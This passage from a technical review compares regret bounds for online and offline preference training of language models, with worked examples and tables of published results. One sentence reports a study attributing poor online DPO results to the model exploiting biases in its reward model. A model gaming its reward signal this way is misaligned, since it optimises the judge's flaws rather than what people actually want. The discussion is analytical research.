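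These figures make the existing greedy bounds useless for such training runs, but they don't show that greedy training fails. The factor e^(2η) covers the worst case, where the current policy is as far as possible from every earlier one. Once training has nearly converged, most recent policies are close to the current one, so their data cover its responses much better. Kim and colleagues' analysis uses this kind of improvement but still requires a large enough batch at the start.

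### Exact fitting and exact sampling

The regret proofs assume that the learner finds the maximum-likelihood candidate. If the candidate it finds instead has a total log-likelihood G below the true function's, the bound on the total squared error increases by G. An average shortfall of 0.03 per comparison would roughly double the bound for the linear head at 2.9 million comparisons. If the shortfall per comparison never shrinks, the error bound grows in proportion to T. Approximate sampling can also make regret grow in proportion to T. A learner with the correct reward loses 0.1/η in every round if its policy has a KL divergence of 0.1 from the Gibbs policy.

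Gradient training can depart from the theory in more basic ways. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with several forms of DPO and often saw training suddenly diverge. In their mathematics runs, keeping the reference policy fixed increased the risk that responses would become very short. Updating the reference policy along with the model helped, but as Xiong and colleagues pointed out, this changes the objective that the theorems analyse.

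Lanchantin and colleagues also found that the model's next-token choices became much less random during online training on mathematics. Adding a term to the objective to preserve randomness did not reliably solve the problem. This matters for the greedy analyses because their learner explores only through the randomness its policy keeps from π0.

### What can experiments confirm?

Several experiments support the practical case for online training. In Lanchantin and colleagues' study, the offline model learned only from the starting model's responses, while the online model learned from its own current ones. In a semi-online version, the policy that generated the responses was updated every ten training steps. For open-ended instructions, an 8-billion-parameter reward model labelled the responses, and a GPT-4 model judged the results. For mathematics, a program checked the answers.

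| Training | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 32.0 | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 53.7% |
| Semi-online DPO | 81.6 | 61.1 | 57.2% |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 58.7% |

The semi-online results are encouraging for the batch versions of the theory, because updating the sampling policy after every step brought little further gain. But gains on one objective did not transfer to another, and online training on open-ended instructions alone lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.4% to 35.0%.

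Part of the advantage of iterative training may not depend on new information from the judge. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) compared offline DPO with three iterations of DPO on models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The original judge, a large reward model, generated labels according to the Bradley–Terry model. In the iterative runs, a smaller preference model fitted to those labels judged the new responses. Iterative DPO performed better even though the original judge supplied no further labels.

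Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the separate preference model, which predicted the judge's choices better than the reward implied by the DPO policy did. They trained a policy offline on this model's predicted probabilities, and it performed about as well as iterative DPO with about 42% less training time. In the regret analyses, online learning helps because the true judge labels new responses, so an advantage gained without new labels is not evidence for those analyses.

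Online training can also do worse than offline training. In *CroCo* (2026), offline DPO improved a 9-billion-parameter model's average score on Danish tasks by about 0.6, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the starting score. *CroCo* attributes this to the online model learning to exploit biases in its reward model. Regret bounds don't rule this out, because regret is measured against the preferences of whatever judge supplies the labels.

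*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested whether choosing comparisons deliberately helps online DPO. On models with up to 7 billion parameters, the selection method had no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each cycle of labelling and updating took about 20 times as long. With a weak judge, win rates could rise above 90% while accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 percentage points. Selection did prevent occasional collapses in accuracy for one 2-billion-parameter model.

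However, this does not test the exploration bonuses in the theory. The method first picks the prompts on which the model's responses are most random, then the response pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. Such pairs are often the least informative, whereas the theoretical methods look for pairs on which plausible reward functions disagree.

None of these experiments can distinguish square-root from logarithmic regret, because they report win rates or benchmark scores rather than the gap to the best regularized policy. A direct test would use a known reward function as the judge, as Zhang and colleagues do, and track the gap as the number of comparisons grows. From 10,000 to a million comparisons, the average gap should fall by a factor of 10 if regret grows like √T, and by about 67 if it grows like log T.

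The test is feasible only under a strong penalty. It requires estimating the best achievable value, (1/η)·log Z, from samples of π0's responses. With rewards between 0 and 1 and η = 1, the terms exp(ηR) that make up Z differ by at most a factor of 2.7, so a million samples estimate the best value to within about 0.001. Under the weaker penalty of η = 25, the terms can differ by a factor of 70 billion, and rare responses that the samples miss may determine that value.

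## How do the bounds compare on one problem?

Two bounds can grow at the same rate in T and still limit different quantities under different assumptions. The table lists the main results, omitting numerical constants and minor logarithmic factors. N is the number of candidate functions or policies (or the covering number), d is the number of features or the eluder dimension, and B is the range of the rewards. "B = 1" means the theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1.

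| Result | Feedback | Class | Extra condition | What it bounds | Exploration | Rate | Role of η and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Bradley–Terry | Linear | None | Regularized regret | Enhancer | d√T | e^B, no η |
| Ye and colleagues | General | Finite | Small eluder coefficient d | Nash gap of one policy | Enhancer | d²·log N/ε² comparisons | No η |
| Xie and colleagues, XPO | Bradley–Terry | Finite policy class | Coverability | Regularized regret | Bonus in the DPO loss | √(C_cov·T·log N) | e^(2B), η only through C_cov |
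| Cen and colleagues, VPO | Bradley–Terry | Linear | Bounded calibration ratio κ | Regularized regret | Optimistic reward fit | √(κdT) | e^(2B + ηB) |
| Chen and colleagues, SE-POPO | Bradley–Terry | Finite | Linear win probabilities | Reward gap of one policy | Staged sampler | d·log N/ε² comparisons | B⁷, vanishing penalty |
| Ben Yahmed and colleagues, GINOP | Bradley–Terry | Bounded covering number | No prompts | Regret on reward alone | Bonus for uncertain pairs | √(T·log N·d_σ) | e^B in the start-up term, no penalty |
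| Zhao and colleagues, *Sharp Analysis* | Bradley–Terry | Bounded covering number | π0 covers the class | Regularized gap of one policy | Two-stage sampling | η·log N/ε comparisons | e^B, plus a term in η² |
| Zhao and colleagues, KL-UCB | Ratings | Finite | Small d | Regularized regret | Bonus | d·log(NT) | η, B = 1 |
| Wu and colleagues, f-divergences | Bradley–Terry | Finite | Small d | Regularized regret | Bonus | d·log(NT) | η, B = 1 |
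| Wu and colleagues, greedy | Bradley–Terry or general | Finite | Small d | Regularized regret or Nash gaps | None | d·log(NT) | e^η as stated, B = 1 |
| Wang and colleagues, greedy | Ratings, Bradley–Terry or general | Finite | None | Regularized regret or Nash gaps | None | log T·log(NT) | ηe^(2η), or ηe^(3η) for general; B = 1 |
| Wang and colleagues, uncertain second response | Bradley–Terry or general | Finite | Small d | Regularized regret or Nash gaps | Most uncertain second response | Smaller of ηd·log(NT) and √(dT·log(NT)) | At most η, B = 1 |
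| Lee and colleagues | General, bilinear | k × k matrix | Diverse features | Nash gaps | Fixed policy for the second response | k⁴·(log T)²/C_min | η |
| Kang | Bradley–Terry | Compact | Uniform gap | Temperature-zero regret | None | Constant | e^(8ηB), for rewards between −B and B |

Published comparisons have fewer columns. Zhao and colleagues compare their bound for rating feedback with older bounds for comparison feedback, and say that they mainly compare the order in T. Their table gives no regret bound for Xiong and colleagues, whose paper has one in its appendix. They also say in a note that the older result depends on an extra factor of e^η. That factor is actually of order e^B, because it comes from the slope of σ. The difference matters in practice because a developer can choose η, while B depends on the judge.

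### One problem, three bounds

The example problem has N = 1,000,000 candidate rewards between 0 and 1, an eluder dimension of 100, T = 100,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, so L = log(NT/δ) is 29.9. Three of the formulas bound the regularized regret of the policy that writes the first response. Each has the same form for ratings and for Bradley–Terry comparisons.

| Bound | Formula | Regret, η = 1 | Regret, η = 3 | Rounds for an average loss of 0.01, η = 1 | The same, η = 3 |
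|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root | √(dTL) | 17,300 | 17,300 | 36 million | 36 million |
| Optimistic, logarithmic | ηdL | 3,000 | 9,000 | 311,000 | 966,000 |
| Greedy, no eluder dimension | ηe^(2η)·log T·L | 2,500 | 417,000 | 288,000 | 81 million |
| Always use π0 | ηT/8 | 12,500 | 37,500 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The last row is for a learner that never updates its policy. Its loss per round is (1/η)·log Z minus the average reward under π0. Hoeffding's lemma limits this to η/8, so the total loss over T rounds is at most ηT/8. At η = 1, the square-root bound is worse than this until about 196,000 rounds. The optimistic bound falls below ηT/8 after about 23,000 rounds for any η. The greedy bound does so after 16,000 rounds at η = 1 and 1.5 million at η = 3.

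All of this ignores constants. With the constants from Wang and colleagues' proofs for Bradley–Terry comparisons, the optimistic bound at η = 1 is about 226,000 and the greedy one about 880,000, while the regret cannot exceed 50,000. The optimistic bound drops below the guarantee for π0 after about 2 million comparisons, and the greedy one after about 12 million. The leading terms help show how the assumptions trade off, but they don't predict a learner's actual regret.

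The rows for linear classes need different inputs. A linear class with 100 features can have an eluder dimension of about 1,660 after 100,000 rounds, so "d = 100" means a much larger class in those rows than it does here.

### Where the greedy and optimistic bounds cross

The factor ηL appears in both logarithmic bounds and cancels. They are equal when e^(2η)·log T = d, which gives

η = ½·log(d/log T) = ½·log(100/11.5) ≈ 1.08.

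Below this value the greedy bound is smaller. At the crossing, the optimal policy changes no response's probability under π0 by more than a factor of e^1.08, or about 3. If two responses are equally likely under π0 and have rewards 1 and 0, the optimal policy still gives the worse one 25% of the time. The greedy bound is therefore smaller only when the penalty is strong enough to keep even the optimal policy quite random.

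The value of η at which the bounds cross depends on the proof. With constants included, it is about 0.96 for ratings and 0.32 for Bradley–Terry comparisons. For comparisons, e^(2η) can be replaced by e^η when the second response comes from π0. This doubles the crossing value, to 2.16 without constants and about 0.64 with the same constants as before. For general preferences, the greedy factor is e^(3η), and the bounds cross at 0.72 without constants.

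There is a second crossing at η = √(T/(dL)), or about 5.8, where the square-root bound becomes smaller than the optimistic logarithmic one.

### Which assumption drives which bound

The next table changes one input at a time, with η = 1 for the three regret bounds.

| Change | Square-root | Optimistic | Greedy | Greedy and optimistic cross at η = | Optimistic and square-root cross at η = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
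| None | 17,300 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 1.08 | 5.8 |
| N = 10¹² | 20,900 | 4,400 | 3,700 | 1.08 | 4.8 |
| d = 1,000 | 54,700 | 29,900 | 2,500 | 2.23 | 1.8 |
| T = 10⁷ | 185,800 | 3,500 | 4,100 | 0.91 | 54 |

Squaring the number of candidates raises the logarithmic bounds by less than half and the square-root bound by about a fifth. The increases are this small because log N is only 13.8 of the 29.9 in L, and the rest comes from T and δ. For a large neural network, log N could be in the billions and would dominate all three bounds.

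The eluder dimension has a much larger effect on the gap between the bounds. Making it ten times as large multiplies the optimistic bound by ten and leaves the greedy one unchanged. With d = 1,000, the greedy bound is the smallest of the three up to η of about 2.15 and the square-root bound is the smallest above that, so the optimistic logarithmic bound is never the smallest.

In practice N and d often change together. For a linear class with k features, log N at width 1/T and the eluder dimension are both of order k·log T. Doubling the number of features therefore roughly quadruples the optimistic bound but only doubles the other two. The greedy and optimistic bounds cross near η = ½·log k, up to constants, which is 2.3 for 100 features and 4.2 for the 4,096 features of the linear head discussed earlier. Even a very large increase in the number of features only slightly widens the range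 of η where the greedy bound is better.

### Which rows cannot be ranked

Some theorems, including one by Ye and colleagues, guarantee one good policy without limiting the losses along the way. With 100,000 comparisons on the problem above, the leading terms of their theorem bound the Nash gap of one of the main agents by about 1.6. This bound is vacuous because the gap cannot exceed 0.5 at η = 1. The square-root regret bound gives an average of 0.17, but it applies to a different algorithm, which adds one comparison per round. Zhao and colleagues make a similar distinction between their regret bound and earlier work by Tiapkin and colleagues. That work had already achieved a sample complexity proportional to η/ε for multi-step problems, but its learner explores freely and only has to return a good policy at the end.

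The algorithms also differ in which policy generates the second response, and most of the bounds leave out that response's regret. Greedy sampling draws it from π0. With two responses of reward 1 and 0, equally likely under π0, and η = 1, π0 has a regret of 0.12 per round, or 12,000 over 100,000 rounds. This is almost five times the greedy bound for the first response, and the regret per round never shrinks because π0 never changes. For Wu and colleagues' optimistic algorithm for f-divergences, counting both responses only about doubles the bound.

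The exploratory algorithm of Wang and colleagues picks the most uncertain response. If this choice is treated as a policy of its own, and the response always has probability one in a million under π0, the policy incurs a penalty of 13.8 per round at η = 1. If real users see both responses, a larger bound that counts both may be preferable to a smaller one that counts only the first.

Bounds on Nash gaps and on regularized reward can look identical but measure regret against different policies, even if the Bradley–Terry model holds. In the same two-response example, the Gibbs policy of the true reward gives the better response 73.1% of the time. The equilibrium policy gives it only 55.8% of the time, because win probabilities differ by less than rewards do, so the same penalty has more effect. A learner that always used the equilibrium policy would have no regret in Nash gaps but about 6,900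 in regularized reward over 100,000 rounds.

The guarantees in the row for Lee and colleagues use a different preference model and different penalties, and they add a coverage condition. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the two sets of guarantees as not directly comparable.

Kang presents the constant bound on temperature-zero regret alongside the logarithmic bound on regularized regret, as results for separate criteria. Low regularized regret doesn't ensure low temperature-zero regret. Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability one in a million under π0, the alternative has reward 0, and the learner's estimate reverses the two rewards. At η = 1, this mistake adds only 0.16 to the regularized regret over 100,000 rounds, because no permitted policy would choose the best response often. The temperature-zero regret is 100,000, the largest possible.

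### From regularized regret to reward

There is a simple conversion to regret on reward alone. Let π_c be any policy chosen for comparison. Since J(π*) is at least J(π_c), and the penalty on π is never negative,

reward of π_c − reward of π ≤ J(π*) − J(π) + (1/η)·KL(π_c‖π0).

Over T rounds, regret on reward alone is at most the regularized regret plus (T/η)·KL(π_c‖π0). This added term grows in proportion to T if the penalty is fixed.

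The two-response example shows how much the measures can differ. The table gives totals over 100,000 rounds for a learner that uses the same policy throughout.

| Policy | Regularized, η = 1 | Reward alone, η = 1 | Regularized, η = 3 | Reward alone, η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs policy of the true reward | 0 | 26,900 | 0 | 4,700 |
| Always the better response | 31,300 | 0 | 1,600 | 0 |
| π0 | 12,000 | 50,000 | 28,500 | 50,000 |

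At η = 1, the policy with zero regularized regret loses 26,900 in reward, about ten times the greedy bound. Choosing at random has lower regularized regret than always giving the better response at η = 1, but higher regularized regret at η = 3.

A developer who cares only about reward can weaken the penalty, but this changes the ranking of the bounds. Suppose the best response to every prompt has a probability of 10% under π0, so the KL divergence of always giving it is log 10, or 2.3. On the common problem, the optimistic logarithmic bound plus the conversion term is smallest at η of about 8.8, where the total is 52,500. The square-root bound doesn't contain η, so a very weak penalty makes the conversion term negligible and leaves 17,300. The greedy bound is the smallest at η = 1, but it grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. Its total never falls below about 150,000, and a learner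 can lose at most 100,000 in reward, so it gives no guarantee on reward alone.
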